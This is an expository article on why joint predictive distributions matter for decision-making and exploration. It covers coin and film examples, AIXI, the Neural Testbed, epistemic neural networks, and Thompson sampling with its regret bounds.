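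De Finetti thought of uncertainty as being about observations the agent has not yet made, with θ as a convenient summary of them. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies this view to neural networks trained to predict each item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Such a network can generate an imagined future by sampling an outcome from its forecast, adding it to the history and forecasting again. After thousands of coin tosses, the share of heads in the imagined future is approximately one draw from the network's posterior over θ. For the trick coin, about half the futures are all heads and the rest all tails. For the fair coin, they all have close to 50 per cent heads. Mittal and colleagues call this procedure multi-step inference.

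### Films, coins and a hundred arms

*From Predictions to Decisions* begins its case for joint predictions with two agents who both give a coin a 1/3 probability of landing tails. One is sure that this is the coin's bias. The other thinks the coin always lands on the same side, which has a 1/3 probability of being tails. The first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1/3. No score based on single tosses before any learning can distinguish the two agents, even though one may be right and the other badly wrong about a given supply of coins.

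The next example shows that the one-step predictive can fail even when the agent decides only once and never learns anything. A service must recommend two films to a user who is equally likely to be of either of two types, and it succeeds if the user enjoys at least one. These are the probabilities of enjoying each film:

| Film | Type 1 user | Type 2 user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
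| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

A service that ranks films by their averages will recommend C and D. Either type of user then dislikes both films with probability 0.27 × 0.5, or about 0.13. If the service had recommended A and B, almost every user would have enjoyed one of them. Multiplying the averages as if they were independent still favors C and D, because it gives them about a 0.85 chance that the user likes at least one film, compared with 0.75 for A and B. The calculation has to account for the fact that the users who dislike A are the ones who like B. Each user's reactions to the films are independent once the type is known, so this dependence comes entirely from uncertainty about the type.

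The paper's third example is a bandit problem with K arms. The agent knows that K − 1 of them give a reward of 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. The last arm always gives the same reward, which the agent considers equally likely to be 1 or 0. The best plan is to try the last arm first, keep playing it if the reward is 1, and otherwise switch to any of the others.

Suppose an agent chooses by one-step forecasts, and its forecast for each of K arms is 0.5. If it breaks ties at random, it takes K rounds on average to reach the last arm, even if it gets a correct new forecast after every round. With 100 arms and a long game, the average delay is therefore 99 rounds. If the last arm yields a reward, the agent loses half a unit of reward in each of those rounds, or about 50 in total. Ties help this agent because they make it try every arm eventually. If the known arms yielded a reward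 51 per cent of the time, it would never try the last arm.

### How accurate the joint predictive must be

Real agents only approximate the joint predictive, and Proposition 2.1 of *From Predictions to Decisions* bounds how much reward they can lose as a result. Let d be the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact joint predictive to the agent's approximation, with both distributions taken over all the outcomes that affect the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that chooses the best action according to its approximation gets an average reward at most √(2d) below that of an agent that uses the exact distribution.

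The proof uses Pinsker's inequality: if two distributions have divergence d, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(d/2). The agent therefore misjudges the expected reward of any action by at most √(d/2). In the worst case, it overrates the action it chooses and underrates the best action, each by √(d/2), so it loses 2√(d/2) = √(2d).

A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the loss to 0.2. To halve that limit, the agent must reduce the divergence to a quarter of its value. When the divergence is 0.5 or more, the limit is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. The result gives only an upper limit, so an agent with a poor joint predictive may still happen to choose well.

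Suppose an agent mistakes the trick coin for a fair one. It still forecasts a single toss perfectly, so d is 0 and it loses nothing on a single bet. For two tosses, it gives each of the four sequences a probability of 1/4, but two of them have probability 1/2 and the other two are impossible. The divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69, which is already too large for the limit to be useful, and each further toss adds the same amount. The paper also derives a limit on regret for agents that use approximate joint predictions in Thompson sampling, which acts on one sampled hypothesis at a time.

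### Why a good one-step forecaster must remember more

Developers usually train and score predictors on one-step forecasts. Theorem 4.1 of *From Predictions to Decisions* shows that a predictor trained this way must still retain more than its next forecast if it has to keep forecasting.

In the theorem, observations arrive one at a time. After each one, the agent computes a new memory from its old memory and the new observation, without going back to earlier data. Its score is the total divergence between the exact one-step forecasts and its own. Let D be the data so far, M the agent's memory and F the whole sequence of outcomes from now until the end. If the agent's remaining forecasts have a total expected divergence of at most ε, then

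I(F; M) ≥ I(F; D) − ε

where I is mutual information, measured with natural logarithms. (The full statement also conditions on the inputs for which the agent makes its forecasts.) The data contain a certain amount of information about the future, and the agent must retain all of it except at most ε.

One-step forecasts, each made after seeing the previous outcomes, multiply together into a joint forecast. For two outcomes, p(y_1) × p(y_2|y_1) = p(y_1, y_2). Log loss turns the product into a sum, so the shortfalls of the individual forecasts add up to the shortfall of the joint forecast. An agent that has forgotten information relevant to future outcomes can't produce the exact joint forecast, and the lost information sets a minimum for its total shortfall.

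For example, suppose an agent sees the trick coin land heads and then forgets the result. That result determined every later toss, so the agent has lost log 2 of information. It must forecast the next toss at 0.5, so its loss on that toss is log 2 higher than that of an agent that remembers. If it remembers the new result, it forecasts perfectly from then on, and its total extra loss is exactly log 2, the theorem's lower bound.

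The theorem doesn't require the agent to store a list of hypotheses. Its memory could hold counts of heads and tails, the raw data, or the internal state of a neural network. The theorem doesn't apply to predictors that can reread the entire history before each forecast, or to agents whose forecasts affect what they observe. The paper conjectures that similar results hold for bandit problems but doesn't prove them.

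Kirsch and colleagues argue that the right way to score a model depends on whether it will keep learning. If the model stays fixed after training, the average one-step loss measures how well it will do. If it updates after each outcome, the joint loss is the right measure, because it equals the sum of the one-step losses when the model updates between forecasts.

### AIXI and its single mixture

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Nobody can run it, because no computer can calculate its forecasts exactly. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate, and it combines them into one mixture:

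ξ(e_1, …, e_n | a_1, …, a_n) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e_1, …, e_n | a_1, …, a_n)

Here a_t is the agent's action at step t, and e_t is what it then observes, including its reward. Each ν is an environment, and its weight w_ν halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. AIXI chooses its actions by backward induction over ξ.

At first sight, AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that an exploring agent needs more than an average. Once it has formed ξ, it plans without referring to the separate environments, but it can still value information correctly. The explanation is that ξ averages the probabilities of whole histories. Dividing the probability of a longer history by that of a shorter one gives the next forecast, which is

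ξ(e_n | history, a_n) = Σ_ν w_ν(history) ν(e_n | history, a_n)

where w_ν(history) is the posterior weight of environment ν. These weights change along every imagined path. When AIXI considers inserting a coin and seeing it fail, its forecast for the next coin already reflects the failure.

If the two green boxes were its only environments, ξ would be the table at the start of this section extended to 100 coins, and AIXI would value the game at 38.61 dollars. A planner that held the initial forecast of 0.45 fixed would keep all its coins. Both use a single averaged model, but AIXI's average is a function of the full history of actions and observations, while the other planner uses only the initial average.

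Even the correct mixture doesn't guarantee that an agent will explore. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. The prior gives heavy weight to worlds in which any departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the policy earns a reasonable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns whether doing so would end its rewards. It is still maximising expected utility under its prior, as the agent with a Beta(100,100) belief was when it stayed with the safe arm.

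### The Neural Testbed

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, examined whether joint predictions matter for the approximate methods used with neural networks. They generated artificial problems by giving random parameters to a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. This network assigned each point on a plane a probability of belonging to one of two classes, and they drew labels from those probabilities. Each method, or agent, trained on 1 to 1,000 labelled points and then predicted the labels of new ones.

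Each agent gets two scores, one for predicting single labels and one for predicting ten labels together. Each score is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true network's probability for the labels to the agent's, so lower is better. Even an ideal Bayesian would score above zero, because it doesn't know the true network.

| Agent | How it represents uncertainty | Accuracy | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels |
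|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | One set of parameters | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | Several networks with different random starts | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | One network with units switched off at random | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | A probability distribution for each parameter | 0.792 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | A network that turns random inputs into parameters | 0.793 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
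| Ensemble with prior functions | An ensemble with a fixed random function added to each member | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | Parameters sampled during noisy training | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The agents perform almost equally well on single labels. On ten labels predicted together, the last three have losses 19 to 31 per cent below that of the single network. Ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop, all popular ways of representing uncertainty, do no better here than a single network that treats the ten labels as independent. The two kinds of ensemble differ only in the fixed random functions, which keep the members' predictions different in regions with little data. These functions helped most with small training sets, and their benefit grew with the number of labels predicted together.

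Osband and colleagues then gave the agents a bandit problem with 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, in which another random network determined the rewards. All the agents except Langevin sampling, which was too slow to include, chose actions by Thompson sampling for 50,000 rounds. Across ten random seeds, agents with a lower ten-label loss had much lower regret, while the one-label loss had no significant correlation with regret. Osband and colleagues also varied the width and type of the networks that generated the problems. The agents' rankings by ten-label loss stayed similar across these networks, as did their rankings by regret. Rankings by one-label loss were much less stable, and were nearly reversed between some pairs of generating networks.

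This is good evidence that agents with equally accurate one-step forecasts can make very different decisions, but weaker evidence that one-step accuracy doesn't matter. The six agents' one-label losses in the table all lie between 0.128 and 0.130, so they vary too little to show much correlation with anything. Thompson sampling also draws hypotheses from the agent's own distribution, so it directly penalises agents whose hypotheses are too similar.

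### The objection that joint scores add little

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, had already tried joint scores and rejected them. They found that in regression, the one-step scores almost entirely determined the joint scores. They explained that a model's errors about individual means and variances far outweigh its errors about correlations, and that the points in a random batch are usually so far apart that their outcomes are almost uncorrelated.

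Wang and colleagues still considered the correlations important. To isolate the correlations, they replaced each model's means and variances with those of a reference model and scored the resulting predictions on batches of highly correlated points. On eight standard data sets, dropout had the worst average rank of seven methods, 4.73, although its one-step scores were good. The best method, a slow but accurate form of posterior sampling, had an average rank of 1.82.

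They also tested whether estimating correlations more accurately helps a model choose its own training data. Each model picked new points to label to improve its predictions at known locations. On artificial data, the usefulness of a model's choices correlated at 0.76 with the accuracy of its estimated correlations. This result supports the Neural Testbed's main conclusion, and it comes from a different research group and a different kind of decision. The two studies' results differ for ordinary ensembles, which came second in this comparison with an average rank of 1.91 but gained almost nothing in the Testbed.

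*From Predictions to Decisions* replies to Wang and colleagues that an accurate joint predictive guarantees good decisions, while an accurate one-step predictive does not. That is true, but a later paper from the same research group found that a joint score on a random batch often can't detect the difference.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, illustrate the problem with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. One agent learns about a coin from its earlier tosses, while another always forecasts 0.5. If the bag holds 1,000 coins and the test consists of ten tosses, each of a randomly chosen coin, there is about a 96 per cent chance that no coin appears twice, in which case the two agents get exactly the same score. In an equally simple problem with continuous inputs, they found that even 10,000 outcomes were too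 few to distinguish the agents clearly once each input had five or more dimensions.

Their solution, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and fills the batch of ten with repeats of those two. The test can then detect whether the agent links outcomes of the same input and whether it wrongly links outcomes of different ones. If the batch repeated only one input, an agent that thought all the coins in the bag shared one unknown bias would get a perfect score but be useless at choosing between them. Osband and colleagues call the method a heuristic and acknowledge that some agents could do well on it and still have poor joint predictions over larger sets of inputs.

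With 100-dimensional inputs in the Testbed, random batches of ten showed no significant difference between the agents. Dyadic batches separated them clearly, in roughly the same order as in the original two-dimensional problems. After tuning, the agents again had similar one-step scores and very different joint scores on ten real data sets, which ranged from 120 measurements of iris flowers to 240,000 images of handwritten digits. These joint scores had a correlation of 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99) with those on the artificial problems.

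These results answer Wang and colleagues' second reason, since dyadic batches are correlated by design. But the experiments with real data tested only the agents' predictions, not decisions based on them. Each test image also has only one recorded label, so repeats of an image always have the same label. Part of an agent's improvement in score can therefore come from assuming that an image's label never varies, which would be a mistake in a problem with noisy rewards.

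### A method that failed the test and still searched well

*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the linearised Laplace approximation that are harder to explain. This method trains one network as usual, then estimates how uncertain the network should be from how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their trained values. The result behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that gives correlated predictions for any set of inputs, so it automatically has a joint predictive.

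They tested two versions on seven of the Testbed's problems, with losses scaled so that guessing each class with equal probability scores 1:

| Method | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.391 ± 0.171 | 0.916 |
| Ensemble | 0.381 ± 0.163 | 0.916 |
| Laplace, tuned during training | 0.567 ± 0.064 | 0.916 |
| Laplace, tuned after training | 0.643 ± 0.064 | 0.915 |

Both Laplace versions did worse than a single network, although all four methods were equally accurate. The margins of error are wide, and the single network's overlaps slightly with that of the better Laplace version. Kristiadi and colleagues had expected Laplace to do at least as well as the network it was built on, and they call for further investigation.

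However, the method did well in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. On three test functions, it matched or beat a standard Gaussian process. In the hardest task, which was to reproduce a 784-pixel image using only a measure of how close each attempt was, it came close within a few attempts, while the standard Gaussian process did no better than random search.

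The two results don't necessarily conflict. In these searches, the program evaluated one input at a time and chose it by expected improvement, which depends on the mean and uncertainty of the function at each candidate but not on the correlations between candidates. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the method's success mainly to the accuracy of the underlying network. They don't state how many labels their Testbed score covered, so it may not be comparable with the ten-label losses. The results do show that a method can score poorly on the Testbed and still perform well on some exploration tasks.

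### Joint predictions in larger problems

Getting an accurate joint predictive from a large network is difficult. Kirsch and colleagues suggest drawing many sets of parameters from an approximate posterior and giving more weight to those that predicted the new data well, which in principle updates the predictions without retraining. But after their first experiments with dropout, on images of handwritten digits, they doubted that current methods are accurate enough for networks with very many parameters. Ensembles need more compute and memory as networks grow, because each member is another network to train and store. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) calls them impractical for large models and looks for a less computationally demanding source of joint predictions to guide exploration in GFlowNets, which are networks that learn to build objects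 such as molecules step by step.

A design that needs less compute adds a small network, called an epinet, to the main one. The epinet takes a random number or list of numbers as an extra input, and each value of that input acts as one hypothesis. To sample a joint prediction, the program holds the random input fixed while it predicts all the outcomes. If it drew a new value for each outcome, the one-step forecasts would be the same, but the correlations between outcomes would disappear.

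*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) uses epinets to choose which compounds to test as possible drugs. Laboratories test compounds in batches, which raises the same problem as recommending two films. If two compounds each have a 0.5 chance of being potent, testing both gives a 0.75 chance of finding a potent one when they are independent, but only 0.5 when they always succeed or fail together. A program that scores each compound separately can fill a batch with near-copies of the same promising molecule.

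The researchers, who work at the drug company Terray Therapeutics, pretrained part of the epinet on functions drawn from a Gaussian process. In artificial tests with inputs of 1 to 64 dimensions, the pretrained epinet had a similar one-step loss to simpler versions but the best joint loss. They then simulated a search for compounds that block EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. Of the 46,000 compounds in the collection, 13,201 were published inhibitors and the rest were computer-generated decoys. The pretrained epinet needed a fifth as many rounds of testing as a greedy method to find a compound as potent as the greedy method's best. On one of the company's own collections, the number of rounds fell by up to a factor of ten.

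The comparison with the greedy method doesn't isolate the effect of joint predictions, because the rule for choosing a batch changed too. The simulation also favoured the pretrained epinet, because the researchers used a Gaussian process both to label the decoys and to generate the pretraining functions. As of 2026, most evidence that better joint predictions improve a network's decisions comes from simulations and fairly small networks. Osband and colleagues excluded language modelling and ImageNet, a very large image collection, from their real-data tests because these two usually require different kinds of network.

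Using the joint predictive can take a lot of computation, even when the agent has a good one. Wang-Henderson and colleagues estimate the expected potency of a batch's best compound by sampling many joint predictions, and the number of samples they need grows with the square of the batch size. Another of their rules chooses the batch most likely to contain the best compound in the whole collection. The number of samples needed for that rule grows with the square of the collection's size, so doubling the collection can require four times as many samples, each covering twice as many compounds.

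## Thompson sampling: acting on one sampled hypothesis

An agent with a good joint predictive may still need a large search tree, or thousands of samples, to choose a single action. Thompson sampling needs one sample per action. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for medical trials, as a way of assigning patients to two treatments while doctors were still finding out which was better. In each round, the agent does the following:

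1. It draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, so a hypothesis with probability 0.3 has a 0.3 chance of coming up.
2. It takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. It observes the outcome and updates the posterior by Bayes' rule.

After taking the best action under a hypothesis sampled from the posterior, Thompson sampling discards that hypothesis and draws a new one for the next round. The chance that it takes a given action therefore equals the posterior probability that the action is best. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the method, also called probability matching, as a common approximation to full Bayesian planning.

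Researchers mostly ignored Thompson sampling until around 2010, although several rediscovered it. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), two articles on the method's practical performance then revived interest, and companies including Microsoft, Google and Netflix have used it.

### A few rounds with two arms

Suppose an agent can play arm A or arm B, each with its own unknown probability of success. It starts with a uniform belief, Beta(1,1), about each probability. The table shows one way the first rounds might go, with invented draws and results.

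| Round | Belief about A | Belief about B | Chance of playing A | Draw for A | Draw for B | Arm played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.35 | A | Success |
| 2 | Beta(2,1) | Beta(1,1) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.71 | B | Failure |
| 3 | Beta(2,1) | Beta(1,2) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.22 | A | Success |
| 4 | Beta(3,1) | Beta(1,2) | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.41 | A | Failure |
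| 5 | Beta(3,2) | Beta(1,2) | 0.80 | | | | |

In round 2 the agent plays B even though A has the higher forecast, because its belief about B is still wide enough to produce a high draw. After the failure in round 4, the agent is less confident that A is the better arm, so it is more likely to try B again.

Exploration fades as the agent learns because the draws become less variable, so nobody has to set an exploration bonus or decide when to reduce it. If the agent's beliefs about two arms are Beta(6,4) and Beta(4,6), the forecasts are 0.6 and 0.4, and it plays the arm with the lower forecast 17 per cent of the time. With ten times the counts, Beta(60,40) and Beta(40,60), the forecasts are the same but it plays that arm only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

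In an example from Russo and colleagues, an agent has played three arms 1,000, 1,000 and 5 times, with 600, 400 and 2 successes. If it started with uniform beliefs, it now forecasts success rates of about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.43. A greedy agent, which always plays the arm with the highest forecast, will probably play the first arm forever. An agent that occasionally picks an arm at random will try the second arm as often as the third, although the second has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling plays the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have nearly the same one-step forecast, but only the third is worth investigating.

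The method also works when there are too many actions to consider separately. In another of Russo and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses among 184,756 commuting routes through a network of roads whose average travel times are unknown. Each morning, it draws one possible average travel time for every road and uses a standard algorithm to find the fastest route under those times. In their simulations, this agent soon performed almost as well as one that knew the true averages, while a greedy agent did not.

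They then added delays that affect many roads on the same day, such as bad weather, without changing the distribution of each road's travel time. An agent that accounted for these shared delays when updating learned substantially faster than one that treated the roads as independent.

### How much it loses compared with the best plan

Thompson sampling doesn't calculate the value of information. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that nobody derived it from a standard optimisation principle such as dynamic programming, which includes methods like backward induction. The green gambling box shows how this can lead to worse decisions.

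Suppose the player with 100 coins uses Thompson sampling to decide whether to insert each one. For the first coin, they draw θ = 0.9 half the time and insert the coin. Otherwise they draw θ = 0, keep the coin and draw again for the next one. After one failure they insert a coin with probability 1/11, and after two failures with probability 1/101. This player expects to gain about 37.7 dollars, compared with 38.6 for the best plan, because they occasionally keep coins when the box is good and continue to try an empty box after two failures.

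A player with a single coin should keep it. Thompson sampling still inserts it half the time, for an average loss of 5 cents, because the method doesn't account for how many rounds are left.

Thompson sampling does well in the bandit problem with 99 arms that pay 1 half the time and a last arm that always pays the same amount, either 0 or 1. Until the agent tries the last arm, it has a one-half chance each round of sampling the hypothesis that this arm pays 1, so the delay averages one round. Its expected regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm, is 0.5 regardless of the number of arms, while the agent that chose by one-step forecasts could lose about 50.

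Thompson sampling also has a general guarantee. Russo and Van Roy showed in 2016 that with K arms, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, its expected regret, averaged over the agent's prior, is at most √(½KT log K). For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 339, or 0.034 per round. The bound grows with the square root of T, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

### Drawing an outcome instead of a hypothesis

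The agent draws a success probability for each arm, such as 0.62. Russo and colleagues warn against the common misreading that it draws an outcome, meaning a success or a failure. An agent that has only the one-step predictive can't draw a success probability, so it might draw each arm's next outcome instead and play the arm with the highest draw.

Suppose one arm gives a reward from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the other always gives 0. After a long period of learning, the agent knows that θ = 1. Ordinary Thompson sampling now draws θ = 1 every time and always plays the better arm. The agent that draws outcomes uses the one-step predictive, a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. About 16 per cent of its draws are negative, and after each of these it plays the arm that gives 0, missing an average reward of 1. Its expected regret is about 16 after 100 rounds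 and 1,587 after 10,000. It can't improve, because its draws vary only through the noise in the rewards, which more data can't reduce.

Mittal and colleagues use this argument to prove in their Theorem 3 that Thompson sampling based only on one-step predictions can have regret that grows linearly with time. If the noise has standard deviation τ, the agent makes the wrong choice with probability Φ(−|θ|/τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Each wrong choice loses |θ| on average.

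Success-or-failure rewards can make the problem worse. Suppose the agent knows that two arms succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If it draws a success or a failure for each arm, plays the arm with the better draw and breaks ties at random, it will always play the worse arm 40 per cent of the time.

Averaging many independent draws from the same one-step predictive reduces the noise, but it also removes the exploration. For a coin with a forecast of 0.5, the average of 1,000 draws is close to 0.5 whether the coin is the fair one or the trick one. The agent then acts almost greedily, because averaging removes the effect of its uncertainty about the coin along with the noise. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, observe that neither one draw nor an average of independent draws can distinguish the two coins.

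Multi-step inference solves this by updating the forecast after each imagined outcome, which distinguishes the two coins. In the example with θ = 1, averaging 100 successive outcomes reduces the standard deviation of the draw from 1 to 0.1, so a negative value is practically impossible. If the agent were still unsure of θ, its averages would continue to vary widely from draw to draw.

Mittal and colleagues tested this in a bandit problem with two arms, C and D, that gave normally distributed rewards. Half the variance of the initial forecast for C came from noise, while almost all of the variance for D came from uncertainty about the arm's mean. They trained a transformer to predict each arm's next reward from its earlier ones, then compared Thompson sampling based on one imagined reward per arm with Thompson sampling based on 100 successive imagined rewards per arm.

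The experiment covered 1,000 games of 100 rounds, each game with new average rewards for the arms. The longer imagined sequences reduced regret by up to 60 per cent. Both agents used the same trained networks, so the difference came from how each agent used the forecasts. However, the networks had trained on the same kinds of arms they later faced, and forecasts on unfamiliar arms would probably be less reliable.

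A second experiment tested active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled. The inputs belonged to 100 clusters, and labels were much noisier in some clusters than in others. For each candidate input, the program generated 20 imagined sequences of 20 labels, averaged each sequence, and measured how much the averages varied. It then requested a label for the input whose averages varied most. Over 50,000 runs, it matched the accuracy of one-step sampling with nearly ten times fewer labels. Mittal and colleagues designed the task to include inputs that were noisy but not informative, which suited the method. The advantage would probably have been smaller if noise had been the same everywhere.

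### Sampling a hypothesis by imagining a future

By de Finetti's theorem, the long-run average of an imagined exchangeable sequence is a draw from the agent's posterior. Cai and colleagues use the same idea to run Thompson sampling on any model that predicts sequences, even one with no explicit hypotheses. They imagine a table with a row for every action and a column for every round, where each cell holds the outcome the agent would get from that action in that round. The agent has seen only the cells for actions it has already taken. To choose its next action, it does the following:

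1. It copies the outcomes it has seen into a blank table.
2. It picks an empty cell and draws an outcome from the model's forecast, given every cell filled so far, whether real or imagined.
3. It repeats this until the table is full.
4. It takes the action whose row has the highest average reward.

The agent then discards the imagined outcomes, records the real one and starts again. If the model's forecasts are correct, the completed table is a draw from the distribution of the true table. The agent therefore chooses each action with the probability that it has the best row, which is the defining property of Thompson sampling. This result follows from multiplying conditional probabilities, so it doesn't require exchangeability.

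Real models have prediction errors, and an agent that acts on a mistaken belief may never collect the data that would correct it. Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2021 that the worst-case regret from a wrong prior can grow with the square of the number of rounds. Cai and colleagues prove a better guarantee for average regret across many tasks, provided the tasks come from the same distribution as the training data and each task's outcomes are exchangeable. They bound the regret using the model's ordinary loss on next-outcome prediction, with no extra multiplier to account for the agent choosing its own data. Developers can therefore improve the guarantee by improving the forecasts, as long as the agent generates whole sequences from them.

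Background information can also reduce exploration. In a news service, the model can use an article's headline before any user has clicked on it. If an action has less than a 1/T chance of being best, Thompson sampling plays it less than once, on average, in T rounds. Suppose there are 1,000 articles and 10,000 rounds, and the headlines leave only 10 articles above that threshold. Cai and colleagues' upper bound on average regret per round then falls from 0.59 to 0.16. In their partly simulated news experiment, using the headlines gave the best results. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the method to problems where the agent gets new information before each decision, such as details of the arriving user. The agent must then simulate future users as well as their responses.

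It is hard to guarantee that a network's imagined sequences represent a consistent belief. Several transformer designs give the same forecast whatever the order of the earlier outcomes. Mittal and colleagues prove that this doesn't make the sequences exchangeable, although the designs' developers had assumed it did. A model's current forecast must also equal the average of the forecasts it might make after the next outcome, or its beliefs will drift as it imagines more data. The researchers also found that these designs predicted no better than a standard transformer and needed more computation to generate long sequences.

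*From Predictions to Decisions* gives a more explicit account of how a shorter imagined future and errors in the joint predictive affect regret. In its version of Thompson sampling, the agent imagines τ rounds in which it sees the outcome of every arm. It then draws average rewards from the belief that someone with the original prior would hold after seeing only this imagined data, and plays the arm with the highest draw. Theorem 5.1 states that

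Regret(T) ≤ √(½KT log K) + KT/√(2τ) + √(2ε) T

where ε is a limit on the expected divergence from the exact joint predictive for the τ rounds to the agent's approximation. The following table gives the value of each term for 10 arms, 10,000 rounds, τ = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001:

| Term | Cause of the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| √(½KT log K) | Exploration by exact Thompson sampling | 339 |
| KT/√(2τ) | Imagining only τ rounds | 2,236 |
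| √(2ε) T | Errors in the joint predictive | 141 |

The terms for short imagined futures and prediction errors both grow in proportion to T, so the agent can't remove those losses by playing longer. Imagining a longer future reduces the first term but makes ε harder to keep small, because the divergence covers every outcome in that future.

The theorem gives an upper limit, which can be very loose. In the problem with 99 random arms and one constant arm, imagining two rounds is enough to identify the constant arm, because its two outcomes always match. But with K = 100 and τ = 2, the limit exceeds 50 units of regret per round, even though the agent can lose at most 1.

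### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

Computing the exact posterior is impractical for most neural networks, so agents need an approximate way to sample hypotheses. Russo and colleagues describe several general methods, including Langevin sampling. Agents that must act quickly often use an ensemble instead, picking one of its networks at random and acting as if it were correct.

A small ensemble can miss options that an agent sampling from the exact posterior would occasionally try. If an arm has a 1 per cent chance of being best, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of ten independent posterior draws ranks it first. An agent that relied on those ten hypotheses would then not try the arm unless new data changed one of them.

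An epistemic neural network generalizes this idea by using a random input z to select one hypothesis. In an ensemble, z is the index of the chosen network, and in an epinet it is the random input to the small added network. To act by Thompson sampling, the agent draws z and takes the action with the highest predicted value for that z.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) compares six network designs in a bandit problem much like the Neural Testbed's, using 30 random seeds. The epinet had lower regret than any other design, including large ensembles, which used orders of magnitude more computation. Its small network had two layers of 15 units each.

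The researchers then compared each design's regret with the quality of its predictions on the Neural Testbed. Bandit performance had a correlation of 0.73 (interval 0.65 to 0.81) with the quality of joint predictions and −0.01 (interval −0.23 to 0.21) with the quality of one-step predictions. This agrees with the original Testbed results and extends them to the epinet, but it is not independent evidence, because the two research teams overlap and the tasks are similar. The intervals are also narrower than six designs can justify, because each design contributes many points, one per seed.

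The same pattern appeared in bsuite, a set of reinforcement-learning tasks that other researchers helped design and that don't use randomly generated networks. The designs differed most in DeepSea, where the only positive reward is at the end of a long run of correct moves. Only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved the large versions. An ordinary ensemble did about as well as a single network, because different starting parameters alone did not make its members disagree enough. The epinet was somewhat more sensitive than the other designs to changes in reward size.

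### One hypothesis for a whole episode

In a bandit problem, the agent can draw a new hypothesis for every action, but in a problem with changing states, this can keep it from completing a plan. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from each end, and a prize is equally likely to be at either end. Each episode lasts ten steps. If the robot draws one hypothesis and keeps it for the whole episode, it walks to one end and finds out where the prize is. If it draws a new hypothesis before every step, it turns left or right at random and has only a 1 in 512 chance of reaching an end.

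In posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, the agent starts each episode by drawing one hypothesis, a complete Markov decision process, from its posterior. It works out the best policy for that process, follows it until the episode ends, and then updates its posterior with everything it saw. Malcolm Strens proposed the method in 2000. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), Osband, Russo and Van Roy proved that its expected regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

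The agent has to solve an ordinary decision process once per episode, which is much easier than planning over beliefs. But it tests only one guess at a time, so it was slower than a Bayes-optimal agent in the grid with a hidden goal. With the epistemic networks tested on bsuite, the agent doesn't need to plan in a sampled world. It draws one z per episode, which selects a prediction of how much reward each action will lead to.

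*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter, 2016) extends the method to worlds that need not have episodes and where what happens next may depend on the agent's entire history. The agent draws a world from its posterior, follows the best policy for that world over a planning period that gradually gets longer, then draws again. If the list of possible worlds is countable and includes the true one, the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best it could still achieve tends to zero.

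A Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 in every round it stays in its room. It gives probability 0.999 to a world where leaving ends all reward forever, and 0.001 to a world where leaving brings a reward of 1 in every round from then on. The Bayes-optimal choice is to stay, because leaving has an expected reward of only 0.001 per round. Staying brings the same reward in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing and never leaves, even if leaving is safe. This is the same kind of prior that kept AIXI on a fixed policy. An agent using Thompson sampling samples the safe world about once in 1,000 draws, and it then leaves and discovers which world is real.

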